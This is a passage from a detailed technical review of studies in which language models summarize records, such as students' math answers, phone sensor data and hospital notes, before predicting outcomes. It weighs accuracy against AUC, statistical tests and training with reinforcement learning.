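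The last column is stronger evidence of this. Giving Qwen2.5-7B a GPT-4o summary to read raised its accuracy by about 12 points, while giving GPT-4o a Qwen summary to read raised accuracy by only two. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B, switching to GPT-4o as the decoder slightly lowered accuracy. A strong decoder can't do much with a summary that leaves out the student's misconceptions. He et al. found the same imbalance on clinical records, where a larger compressor helped much more than a larger predictor, although their compressors saw the question.

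Gaps of one or two percentage points in this table are weak evidence of a real difference, because GPT-4o in both roles scored 80.9% in the pairing test and 82.5% in the main comparison with the same settings.

Weak models may benefit most from a summary written by a strong one. Qwen2.5-7B was right 65.5% of the time when it read the record itself and 76.5% when it read GPT-4o's summary. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 52.5% to 71.5%. These aren't fair measurements of the accuracy gap, since GPT-4o wrote the summaries, but they suggest a practical setup in which an expensive model writes the summary once and a cheap model makes the predictions. With GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model, accuracy was about two points below that of GPT-4o reading the record directly.

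### Longer summaries

Berthon and van der Schaar use one Eedi student to illustrate why the gap narrows with longer summaries. GPT-4o summarized the student from 30 answers, in 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The decoder's predictions were wrong on two of the four test questions when it used the 128-token summary, but right on all four when it used either of the longer ones.

The 128-token version also seems to have been misleading. It lists rounding and function machines (diagrams that apply a rule to an input number) among the student's weaknesses, while the 256-token version lists rounding numbers greater than 1 and finding the output of a function machine among the strengths. A student can be good at one kind of rounding and bad at another, but 128 tokens left little room for that distinction. The encoder merged the topics under broad labels and misclassified some of them.

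This example covers one student and four questions, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. It fits the arithmetic results, where the short summary also keeps the general level of skill but loses the exceptions.

A 128-token summary is roughly 100 words, short enough for a teacher to read one for every student in a class. A 512-token summary is closer to 400 words. The Eedi and XES3G5M accuracies in the main comparison all come from the 512-token limit, so they provide little evidence of how accurate predictions would be from the shorter summaries a teacher might prefer. The trend across summary lengths suggests that shorter summaries would lose more accuracy.

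### Comparison with models trained on student data

Education researchers have specialized models for this task. Knowledge-tracing models, usually small neural networks, learn from many students' answers to predict a student's next answer. Cognitive-diagnosis models estimate how well each student has mastered each skill at a fixed point in time. Berthon and van der Schaar compared the bottleneck with nine knowledge-tracing models and five cognitive-diagnosis models.

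The first version reported four knowledge-tracing networks on Eedi, each averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy on Eedi |
|---|---|
| AKT (trained) | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o, summary | 68.2% |
| SAKT (trained) | 68.0% |
| DKVMN (trained) | 66.9% |
| DKT (trained) | 64.7% |

GPT-4o's summaries came third, though the model was not trained on student data. The best network, AKT, scored nearly four points higher. All the trained networks used default settings, so tuning might have improved their scores.

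The networks also had little training data, since the filtered Eedi set has only 623 sessions, including those held back for testing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained similar networks on 12,800 students, with up to 50 answers from each. DKT reached 71.8% and SAKT 72.7%, compared with 64.7% and 68.0% in the smaller study. The two studies selected their students differently, so more data may not explain the whole improvement.

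The language models in their test did much worse. They read the raw record through a prompt worded almost like the direct prompt in the bottleneck study. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.5%, the same as always predicting that the student would answer correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6%, almost exactly its direct-prompting score on Eedi in the first version of the bottleneck study, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.6%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models not inferring that students usually answer correctly. A prompted model has to infer this from the record it is given, whereas a trained network learns it from the training data.

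All three models are small or inexpensive, and the study did not test summaries. It is relevant here because direct prompting is the standard of comparison, and a summary that matches direct prompting with a model of this kind may still score six or more points below a trained network.

The comparison also favored the trained networks because, although the test students were new, the networks had seen the questions in training. A network that identifies questions by number can't predict the answer to a question that no earlier student has attempted, whereas a language model can read the new question. However, a written summary requires the text of the questions, and many older datasets contain only their numbers.

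The bottleneck's main advantage in prediction is that it needs little data. On the simulated students, Berthon and van der Schaar plotted accuracy against the total number of answers each method used. They counted the answers from all the training students for the trained networks, but only the test student's own answers for the bottleneck. Bottlenecks built on strong language models reached accuracy comparable to the networks' with far fewer answers, a difference they describe as orders of magnitude in the number of student records. In the revision, the records ranged from 5 to 50 answers.

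Those runs allowed 256 tokens and written reasoning, so their accuracies can't be measured against those in the main comparison. The count of answers also leaves out what the language model learned before it was given any student data. GPT-4o can already relate 7 × 8 to 7 × 9, while a network given only question numbers has to learn that connection from students' mistakes.

This head start is valuable on a new platform or course, where few students have answered any questions, but it doesn't last long. AKT overtook GPT-4o on Eedi after training on only a few hundred sessions.

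Cognitive-diagnosis models are harder to compare because they fit separate numbers for each student and can't make predictions for a student who wasn't in the training data. Berthon and van der Schaar therefore fitted those numbers to each test student's earlier answers, then had the models predict the four held-back answers. They consider this equivalent to a language model reading the student's record.

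Such a model produces a set of scores. For one simulated student, the scores were 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The language model's summary of the same student mentioned difficulty with multiplying by 6 or 7. That difficulty affects the multiplication score, but a teacher could not identify it from the score alone.

### Running time

How much longer the bottleneck took than direct prompting varied between the datasets. Times are averages over models, in seconds:

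| Method | Simulated | Eedi | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive diagnosis, training included | 25 | 69 | 131 |
| Knowledge tracing, training included | 181 | 149 | 242 |
| Direct prompting | 269 | 629 | 479 |
| Summary | 445 | 1,384 | 1,353 |

Predicting through the summary took on average 1.7 times as long as direct prompting on the simulated students, 2.2 times on Eedi and 2.8 times on XES3G5M. These averages cover very different models, and the standard deviation for the summary is larger than the mean on every dataset. The knowledge-tracing networks also ran on a different graphics card.

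The ratio depends on how many questions there are per student. Direct prompting reads the whole record again for each question, while the bottleneck reads it once. Let P be the time direct prompting needs per question, E the time to write the summary and D the time to predict one answer from it. For k questions, direct prompting takes kP and the bottleneck takes E + kD. If the bottleneck takes twice as long for four questions, then E + 4D = 8P, and the two routes take equally long when

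k = E / (P − D) = (8P − 4D) / (P − D)

The break-even point is therefore 8 questions if D is negligible and 12 if D is half of P. With more questions than that, the summary is faster. Software that stores the processed record between questions would reduce P and raise the break-even point.

A learning platform could easily pass that point. Bhattacharyya and colleagues based their cost estimates on 40 predictions per student per year. For 100,000 students, direct prompting with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $2,322 a year, compared with less than $2 for a trained network. Writing a summary once and using it 40 times might reduce the cost of using the language model. But in their test the student's record grew with every answer, and a platform that rewrote the summary each time would lose the saving.

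## How far do those experiments support "comparable accuracy"?

The experiments on students are too small to show that a written summary lowers accuracy by at most two points. For the open models, the drop also appears larger when measured by AUC than by accuracy.

Berthon and van der Schaar changed their claim between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, they claimed a loss within 2% and used the phrase "comparable accuracy" for the comparison with trained knowledge-tracing networks. In the revision's abstract, they call the accuracy "competitive" and don't mention direct prompting.

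### Accuracy rose while AUC fell

Accuracy and AUC conflict most for Gemma 3 12B on the simulated students. NeuralCDM, a cognitive-diagnosis model trained on student answers, is a useful comparison because it has the same AUC as Gemma's direct predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, direct prompting | 63% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B, summary | 79% | 0.85 |
| NeuralCDM | 90% | 0.96 |

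Gemma's accuracy was 16 points higher with the summary than with the raw record, but its AUC was much worse. Given one question that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, Gemma put them in the wrong order 4% of the time with the raw record and 15% of the time with the summary.

A badly placed cut-off would explain both results. The point where "Yes" becomes more likely than "No" may not be the best place to separate right answers from wrong ones. The simulated students got about 55% of their questions right. Out of 100 questions, a model that ranks them well but predicts "No" too often might correctly predict all 45 wrong answers but only 18 of the 55 right ones, for an accuracy of 63%. A model that predicts "Yes" too often could get the same score.

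The AUC also sets a minimum for what a better cut-off could achieve. If a share π of the answers are right, at least one cut-off has

accuracy ≥ 1 − √(2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC))

If every cut-off made many mistakes, many pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUC would be lower. With π = 0.55 and an AUC of 0.96, the best cut-off must therefore be at least about 86% accurate. Changing only the cut-off could have put direct prompting about seven points above the summary's 79%.

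The summary might also do better with a different cut-off, but the formula can't be used to calculate by how much. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The best accuracy is then about 89% for an AUC of 0.96, close to what NeuralCDM achieved, and 77% for an AUC of 0.85. The summary's actual accuracy of 79% is slightly above 77%, so its cut-off was probably already near the best one. On this estimate, using the best cut-offs would turn Gemma's 16-point gain from the summary into a loss of at least ten points.

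The summary produced a reading gain, but it came from where the yes/no line fell, not from a better understanding of the student. The gain still matters to someone who uses the prompts as they are, who gets 79% from the summary and 63% from the record. But a cut-off is easy to move. A few hundred answers from other students would be enough to choose one, or a platform could set it so that the share of "Yes" predictions matches the share of right answers in the records.

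Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case, but direct prompting usually did better with the other open models too. Across four open models and three datasets, direct prompting had the higher AUC in nine comparisons and the summary in two, with one tie. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models made predictions about the same students, so this evidence is only suggestive.

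### Which way models lean

Other studies have found leanings in both directions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering yes/no questions in English lean toward "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. People tend to lean toward agreeing.

In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they asked models to predict students' answers in mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B was correct for 85.4% of the questions that students got right but only 12.6% of those they got wrong. It therefore predicted a right answer about equally often for both groups (85.4% and 87.4%), so its predictions contain almost no information about the student.

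A better cut-off can't help a model whose scores rank the questions badly. Gemma's scores ranked them well, so a better cut-off could fix its problem, but we could not have told the two cases apart from accuracy alone.

Berthon and van der Schaar report no AUC for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is a serious omission. They asked these models for "Yes" or "No" and recorded only the word, so they had no scores to rank. These are the strongest models and the ones a school would most likely use, but we can't tell whether a small difference in accuracy comes with a larger difference in ranking, as it did for Gemma.

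Researchers can calculate an AUC for closed models. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave a numerical probability that a learner would complete the next step correctly, which allowed an AUC calculation that yes/no answers did not. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports a median AUC of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini across many prediction tasks, with some tasks below 0.5 and others above 0.9. The student experiments could also calculate an AUC for both direct prompting and prediction through a written summary.

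### The changed baseline

Gemma's 16-point gain appears only in the revision, where its direct score is 63% instead of the first version's 79%.

The two appendices list the same settings for this test, so the settings don't explain the drop. The revision averages over three runs, but that doesn't explain it either, because averaging should not lower a score by 16 points.

The AUC of 0.96 suggests that Gemma could still use the record. If it couldn't, for example because a change to the prompt cut off part of the record, it would also have ranked cases less accurately. The more likely cause is a shift in the balance between "Yes" and "No", which a small change in wording or formatting could produce. The first version compared the two routes only on accuracy, so there is no earlier AUC to check this against. Until someone finds the cause, the 16-point gain is better treated as a result about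 one prompt than as a benefit of summaries.

### Always predicting a right answer

In the two real datasets, students got most questions right, so a program that always answers "Yes" is a strong baseline. The table compares it with GPT-5.

| | Simulated | Eedi | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 55% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-5, direct prompting | 87% | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-5, summary | 87% | 68% | 76% |

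The first row is the share of right answers in each whole dataset, which may differ by a few points from the share among the test questions. On Eedi, GPT-5 with a summary does no better than the program that ignores the student. On XES3G5M, it scores nine points below that program, and direct prompting scores four points below it.

On Eedi, direct prompting was 71% accurate, only three points better than always answering "Yes", and using the summary lost all three points. Gemma 3 12B's gain on Eedi, from 58% to 62%, may not reflect any better knowledge of the student. Both scores are below the 68% that always answering "Yes" would achieve, so the model could have gained accuracy just by answering "Yes" more often.

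Berthon and van der Schaar comment on the class imbalance in their appendix and list AUC alongside accuracy there. The AUC addresses the problem for the open models, but not for the GPT models without one.

A model can score below the baseline and still have learned something. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose study is the closest thing to an independent check of the direct-prompting results, also reported macro F1. Macro F1 gives equal weight to how well a model identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. On their data, a model that always predicted a right answer would score about 0.40.

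| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.579 |
| SAKT (trained) | 72.7% | 0.669 |

The three prompted models rank in opposite orders on accuracy and F1. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy but the highest F1, probably because it correctly predicted more of the students' wrong answers while also raising many false alarms. A teacher looking for students who need help might prefer it to Gemini. All three models scored well below the trained network on both measures.

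The simulated-student data doesn't have this problem, because on both routes GPT-5 scored 32 points higher than always answering "Yes" would. The simulation is artificial, but this result makes it the best evidence that a summary can keep most of what a model would use from the record.

Worden and colleagues found a similarly weak result on a more balanced set of real answers, where always predicting a right answer would be correct 51.3% of the time. The best of their four models beat that by five percentage points and others by about one. The researchers gave the models the full text of the questions and did not use summaries.

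### How precise are the scores?

The error bars in the revision reflect only the differences among the three runs of each method, so they don't show how much the result would change with other students.

The Eedi test has 400 predictions. If each prediction is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.68 × 0.32/400) = 0.023

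or 2.3 points. The 95% interval around an accuracy of 68% therefore runs from about 63% to 73%.

Predictions about the same student aren't independent, because a summary that misses a misconception can cause several errors. This dependence multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per student and ρ measures how strongly predictions cluster by student into correct and incorrect. In the test with 20 questions for each simulated student, the spread in GPT-4o's accuracy implies a ρ of roughly 0.07. With four questions per student, that ρ would raise the Eedi standard error from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Real students could have a higher or lower ρ.

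Rerunning the same model does little to reduce this error. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, GPT-4.1's predictions were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.77 between runs. But resampling the data gave a 95% interval of 0.480 to 0.575 for its AUC, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the model received more context, the interval was 0.525 to 0.619.

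The accuracy gap is more uncertain than either score, because both scores contain error. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the gap in the two strongest models, calculated as if the two methods had been tested on separate sets of independent questions. A positive gap means predictions made through the summary were less accurate.

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
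| GPT-5, simulated | 0 | −3.3 to 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, simulated | 5 | 1.3 to 8.7 |
| GPT-5, Eedi | 3 | −3.4 to 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, Eedi | 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 |
| GPT-5, XES3G5M | 5 | 1.0 to 9.0 |

GPT-4o's loss on the simulated students and GPT-5's loss on XES3G5M are probably real, because their intervals exclude zero. The other three results are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of more than three points.

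These intervals are somewhat too wide in one respect, because they don't account for both routes answering the same questions. A difficult question tends to lower both scores, so its effect on the gap between them partly cancels out. Anyone with the individual predictions could calculate narrower intervals by counting the questions that only one route answered correctly.

### Testing for "no more than two points worse"

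In the first version, Berthon and van der Schaar put a summary's score in bold if it was no more than two points below direct prompting. In the revision they replaced this simple comparison with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that they vary equally. They describe the null hypothesis as

accuracy(summary) ≥ accuracy(direct) − 0.02

and put a result in bold when p < 0.05.

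The test as described has its null and alternative hypotheses swapped. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, so here it would indicate that the summary is more than two points worse, but the bold type is supposed to mark summaries that are close enough. The error may be only in the description, and the table may be based on the correct test.

The correct procedure is a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the summary is worse by at least the permitted margin, accuracy(summary) ≤ accuracy(direct) − 0.02. The test rejects this hypothesis if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the gap, direct minus summary, is below two percentage points. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small experiment would almost never find one.

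None of the five comparisons in the table meets this standard. All the upper limits are above three points, and the slightly lower limits for a one-sided test at the 5% level would still be above two. GPT-5 on the simulated students comes closest. For that comparison, a paired test would be precise enough to confirm that the loss is under two points if the two routes gave different predictions on fewer than about 12% of the questions.

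Reversing the hypothesis would not be enough to fix the published test, because the test's data are the three runs of each method. Direct prompting of an open model is not random when the program just compares two token scores, so if the runs used the same students, their accuracies should be nearly identical. The test would then treat an accuracy measured on 100 students as almost exact.

The margin also needs a justification. In drug trials, researchers usually set the margin so that a new treatment must keep a good part of the old one's advantage over a placebo. Here, the equivalent of a placebo is always answering "Yes". GPT-5's direct predictions on Eedi beat that baseline by three points, so with a two-point margin, a summary could lose two-thirds of the advantage and still pass. AKT, the best of the trained networks in the first version, beat the baseline by only four points. A two-point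 margin is much easier to defend on the simulated students, where the advantage is 32 points.

A convincing test would need more predictions, though not necessarily more students. If the two routes are equally accurate but disagree on a fifth of the questions, a paired test would need about 3,100 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of confirming that the summary loses less than two percentage points of accuracy. Prompted models need no training students, so all 623 filtered Eedi sessions could be used for testing. Each session has at least ten answers left after the 30 in the record, which gives more than 6,200 predictions. With ρ at 0.07, clustering would make these equivalent to about 3,800 independent predictions, which would still be enough.

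## Does training the summary writer remove the loss?

Training can remove the loss in some tasks. In one study of phone data, a trained bottleneck made slightly smaller errors than a direct predictor trained on the same cases. Many of the larger reported gains come from comparing a trained bottleneck with an untrained direct predictor, which mixes the effect of the summary with that of the training.

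### How an encoder learns from predictions

Researchers rarely have ideal summaries for an encoder to imitate, but they often know the outcomes. They can therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn a high score, called the reward. Berthon and van der Schaar and *TimeSRL* both use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each record, one training step works like this:

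1. The encoder reads the record and writes several different summaries.
2. The decoder reads each summary and makes its predictions.
3. Each summary i receives a reward r_i, such as the share of predictions that were right.
4. A program compares that reward with the others in the group and computes the summary's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
5. An update makes every token of a summary with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely.

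Suppose an encoder writes four summaries of student 1585, and a decoder uses each to predict the same 20 answers. These results are invented:

| Summary | Right out of 20 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at multiplication, weak at subtraction | 15 | 0.75 | −0.82 |
| Solid in all four operations, sometimes careless | 15 | 0.75 | −0.82 |
| Solid, but fails with negative results | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
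| Solid, but fails with negative results, carrying and multiplying by 7 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.63 |

The mean reward is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.061, so the last summary's advantage is 0.10/0.061, or 1.63. After the update, the encoder is more likely to write a summary that mentions carrying and the number 7 when given a similar record.

The training signal is crude because every word in a summary gets the same advantage, so a false statement in the best summary is reinforced as much as the useful ones. If all four summaries get the same reward, the encoder learns nothing from that student. If three summaries each lead to 16 correct predictions and the fourth leads to 17, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, even though the extra correct prediction may be luck. Training has to average out this noise over many students.

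The reward also doesn't require the text to be clear or complete. A second term in the training objective penalizes the encoder for moving too far from the original model, which helps keep the language fluent.

### Anxiety and depression from phone data

*TimeSRL* predicts how anxious or depressed people say they are from 14 days of data from their phones and wearables. The data include 12 daily measurements in the GLOBEM dataset and 15 in the College Experience dataset, such as hours of sleep, time at home and number of phone unlocks. Anxiety and depression are each scored from 0 to 6, based on two questionnaire items.

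A single copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, writes the summary and then predicts the score from it. Each training update therefore changes both how the model writes summaries and how it predicts from them. The reward is 1 for the exact score, 0.71 for a prediction one point off and 0.25 for a prediction two points off. The model can reason before it writes the summary, but only the summary reaches the prediction step.

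Each dataset has three groups that share no people or dates. The researchers tested on each group in turn after training on the other two. The GLOBEM groups come from different populations and from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes the test hard. The College Experience groups all come from one college.

The table gives the mean absolute error for each method, so lower is better.

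| Method | GLOBEM anxiety | GLOBEM depression | College anxiety | College depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 1.37 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5, summary | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 2.19 | 2.87 | 2.36 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, summary | 3.42 | 4.20 | 3.94 | 4.58 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, direct | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, summary | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

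Without training, the summary made predictions worse in every case, and it increased GPT-5's error by 15% to 31%. After training, predictions made from the summary had an error 0.05 to 0.12 points lower than the direct predictor's, and all four differences were statistically significant.

One example suggests why the untrained summaries did so badly. A person with an anxiety score of 1 slept only about 2.3 hours one night. GPT-5's summary described "recurrent hyperarousal, avoidance, and social withdrawal", and GPT-5 then predicted a score of 4. The trained model's summary described the short night as an outlier and sleep efficiency as mostly stable, and the model predicted 1. In all three examples in the study, the untrained summaries led to predicted scores that were too high.

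If that is typical, part of the accuracy lost with an untrained summary writer comes from predictions that are too high on average, a problem similar to the badly placed cut-off in the student experiments. Subtracting a constant from each of GPT-5's predictions might have recovered some of that accuracy. The study reports only mean absolute error, so it doesn't show whether predictions made from the summaries also ranked people less accurately.

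The errors of the untrained Qwen3-4B support the same conclusion. With untrained summaries, its average error was above 3 points on all four tasks, while a program that always predicted 3 would have an average error of at most 3. Qwen3-4B probably had to learn first that most people score low, which a direct predictor can learn just as easily.

For a fair comparison, the direct baseline needs the same training as the bottleneck. On GLOBEM, the trained bottleneck cut the error of untrained direct prompting by 0.95 points for anxiety and 1.65 for depression. Training the direct predictor achieved about nine-tenths of both reductions without a summary. The researchers' method also reduced the error by 38% to 62% on three other models, but they compared those models only with untrained direct prompting.

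The remaining advantage is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. That was enough for the bottleneck to beat the best specialized method on GLOBEM, which had errors of 1.28 for anxiety and 1.26 for depression. The trained direct predictor did no better there than linear regression. The significance test resampled the test predictions, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

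### What could explain the advantage?

*TimeSRL* attributes it to distribution shift, where the people in the test differ from those in the training data. A direct predictor might learn that 80 phone unlocks a day is a sign of anxiety in one group, then make mistakes in a group that uses phones more. A summary that mentions "a spike in phone use on day 9" leaves out the misleading number. Losing information can therefore help when the same detail means different things in different groups.

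If this explanation is right, the summary should help more when the shift is larger. For anxiety, it reduced error relative to the trained direct predictor by 7.5% on GLOBEM, which had the larger shift, and by 4.4% on College Experience. But for depression the reductions were 9.0% and 9.6%, so the gain was slightly larger under the milder shift. A test on new cases from the training groups would be more informative, since the advantage should shrink or disappear there, but all the experiments held out whole groups.

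The researchers also trained the bottleneck on one dataset and tested it on the other, which uses different devices and measurements. On GLOBEM, the error rose from 1.24 to 1.29 for anxiety and from 1.22 to 1.43 for depression. The transferred model still beat untrained prompting and the specialized method ReOrder. The shift was larger than in the main experiment, but this test did not include a trained direct predictor.

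Extra computation is another possible explanation. The summary version runs the model twice for each prediction and writes two outputs instead of one in each training attempt. Both versions could reason before answering, so the difference isn't simply that only one could. But the study doesn't report matching the amount of text the two versions generated. A stricter comparison would let the direct version use the extra computation, for example by averaging several predictions.

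The summaries were also long, and the reward had no penalty for length. In the example above, the trained model wrote about 1,500 words, compared with about 500 for the untrained models. The record it summarized has only 168 numbers (12 measurements for each of 14 days), so the summary had about nine words per number, enough in principle to repeat the whole record. The result is good evidence that a model can predict well from text alone, but little evidence about summaries short enough to read at a glance.

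Each trained model also predicted only one score, either anxiety or depression, so its encoder could specialize in whatever predicts that score. Nothing prevented the encoder from writing an assessment into the summary. Berthon and van der Schaar's encoder had a harder task, because its reward depended on 20 questions that it had not seen.

Practice in writing summaries may also improve the model. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) tested this with problems that a user reveals bit by bit. One set of models learned to answer from the full conversation, and another learned to keep a written memory as the pieces arrived. The models trained with a memory were 15 to 36 percentage points more accurate, and they kept their advantage when they answered from the full conversation without a memory. At least in that study, the benefit didn't depend on hiding the raw input.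 Nobody has reported the same check for the phone data, which would mean giving the raw record to the model trained on summaries.

### Other comparisons with a trained direct predictor

In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) provide a second test, using hospital records to predict whether patients would return to hospital and which drugs patients would receive at their next visit. They trained Gemma-2-2B to predict from doctors' discharge notes or summaries of them, together with coded data on diagnoses, procedures and drugs. They rewarded each summary according to how much it reduced the predictor's loss relative to its best earlier results for the same patient. The idea comes from *RLPF* (2024), which trained a model to summarize users' activity in a similar way.

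In the table, readmission scores are AUCs and drug scores are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of recommended drugs that were prescribed with the share of prescribed drugs that the model recommended. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV are two databases of American hospital patients.

| Text given to the trained predictor | Readmission, MIMIC-III | Readmission, MIMIC-IV | Drugs, MIMIC-III | Drugs, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
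| Raw notes | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.298 | 0.363 |
| Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.309 | 0.371 |
| Summaries by Gemma, trained to imitate GPT-5.4 mini | 0.684 | 0.701 | 0.305 | 0.367 |
| Summaries by Gemma, after reinforcement learning | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.326 | 0.388 |

Here even summaries from a writer not trained for the task helped, producing about half of the total gain on readmission. Discharge notes are long and repetitive, so there is more to gain from shortening them than from shortening 168 numbers. The improvement in AUC is also useful evidence, because choosing a better cut-off can't change AUC.

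The predictor could also see the coded data, so the summary wasn't its only source of information. Without the codes, the trained summaries reached AUCs of only 0.661 and 0.685, and the study gives no result for raw notes without the codes to compare them with. If the predictor had to cut off long notes, some of the gain may also have come from the summaries fitting more of the patient's history into the prompt.

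Predictions from a summary can also be slightly less accurate than those a trained predictor makes from the full text. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a job-search system whose ranking model had learned from complete job descriptions. The researchers trained a summarizer with rewards from that ranking model and a penalty for length. The summaries were 89% shorter than the descriptions and lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by about 2% or less. The full text had an advantage because the ranking model had not learned from summaries. The researchers also had a reason to accept some loss, since shorter texts take less computation to process.

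*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) compared ways for an AI agent to handle a long history, using the same training for each on Qwen3.5-9B. One method, SUPO, replaces old history with summaries. Another, GrepMem, also condenses the history but can search the original for details. On one benchmark, training reduced GrepMem's lead over SUPO from 4.1 to 0.9 points, which suggests that the trained summaries omitted little of importance. On a second benchmark, GrepMem was still 8.8 points ahead after training. Training helps a summary writer choose what to keep, but some tasks depend on details it cannot anticipate.

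### Training in the student experiments

Berthon and van der Schaar trained an encoder, Gemma 3 12B, to summarize simulated students in at most 128 tokens. They kept the decoder, Gemma 3 27B, fixed. During training, the encoder wrote five summaries at a time for each of 800 students and was rewarded for the decoder's accuracy on 20 questions outside the student's record. Its summaries soon led to better predictions than GPT-4o's did.

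| Misconceptions | Students | GPT-4o | Gemma before training | Gemma after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 98% | 92% | 99% |
| One | 17 | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Two | 23 | 81% | 80% | 89% |
| Three or more | 135 | 77% | 74% | 82% |

Average accuracy across all students rose from about 78% to 85%, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. The gains were largest for students with at least two misconceptions. Berthon and van der Schaar describe these gains as 10 to 11% improvements over GPT-4o, but according to their table, those figures are improvements over Gemma before training. The advantage over GPT-4o was eight points for students with two misconceptions and five for those with more.

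In general, the summaries did not become significantly better at identifying misconceptions during training, so most of the extra accuracy must come from something else. They did improve for one student who failed any multiplication involving 9. The encoder missed this problem at first but described it correctly by the end of training.

These results show that a small trained encoder can beat a larger untrained one, but not that training removes the loss, because nobody trained a direct predictor on the same 800 students. A better cut-off alone could have made the untrained Gemma 3 12B at least about 86% accurate from the raw records, compared with 85% for the trained encoder. These figures come from tests with different numbers of questions, so a one-point difference means little, but they show no clear advantage for the trained summaries.

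In a separate experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar kept GPT-5 as the encoder and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B as the decoder on real students' answers. The table compares this setup with models that were not fine-tuned. The experiment used an English translation of XES3G5M, and the GPT-5 runs have no AUC.

| Method | Eedi accuracy | Eedi AUC | XES3G5M accuracy | XES3G5M AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 summary, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 0.73 | 83% | 0.76 |
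| GPT-5 summary, GPT-5 | 68% | – | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, direct | 71% | – | 81% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B, direct | 58% | 0.71 | 30% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, direct | 67% | 0.76 | 33% | 0.78 |

Using a summary had lowered GPT-5's score by three points on Eedi and five on XES3G5M. Fine-tuning the decoder recovered most of the loss on Eedi and more than made up for it on XES3G5M. The fine-tuned decoder also had a higher AUC on Eedi than any of the specialized student models.

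However, some of the gain may come from learning how often students answer correctly, which matters a lot on XES3G5M. Gemma 3 27B ranked the answers best of the models in the table, but its predictions were right only 33% of the time because it predicted far too often that students would answer incorrectly. The fine-tuned decoder's 83% accuracy is still below the 85% from always predicting a correct answer.

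Gemma 3 27B, without fine-tuning, had a slightly higher AUC with the raw records than the fine-tuned decoder had with GPT-5's summaries. The differences of 0.03 and 0.02 are small for tests of this size, and the 27B model is more than twice as large as the decoder. But it was not trained on student data and did not use GPT-5, so the result gives little reason to think that the summaries preserved everything useful.

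Here too, an equally trained direct predictor is missing. One would be easy to add, because each record has only 30 answers and the prompts would not be much longer.

### Training without known outcomes

An encoder can also learn from a model's own behavior. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) trained a model to summarize unfinished reasoning. Another model, the solver, works on a problem for about 4,000 tokens. The summarizer then condenses nearly all of that work into at most 512 tokens, and the solver continues from the problem, the summaries so far and the last 128 tokens of its own text.

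To train the summarizer, Cao and Xie first let the solver continue from its full reasoning and recorded eight continuations. They then measured how much less likely each recorded token became when the solver saw a summary instead:

Δ = log p(token | summary) − log p(token | full reasoning)

A good summary keeps Δ close to zero, so this is an approximate test of sufficiency. A plain average of Δ favored copying the end of the reasoning, because the next few words depend mostly on the last few. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to tokens that were hard to predict from the end of the text alone. They used GRPO with eight summaries per problem, and the training required no correct answers.

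Their simplest test was a list of 64 unrelated multiplications, which a small solver had to work through in order.

| What the solver could see of its earlier work | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
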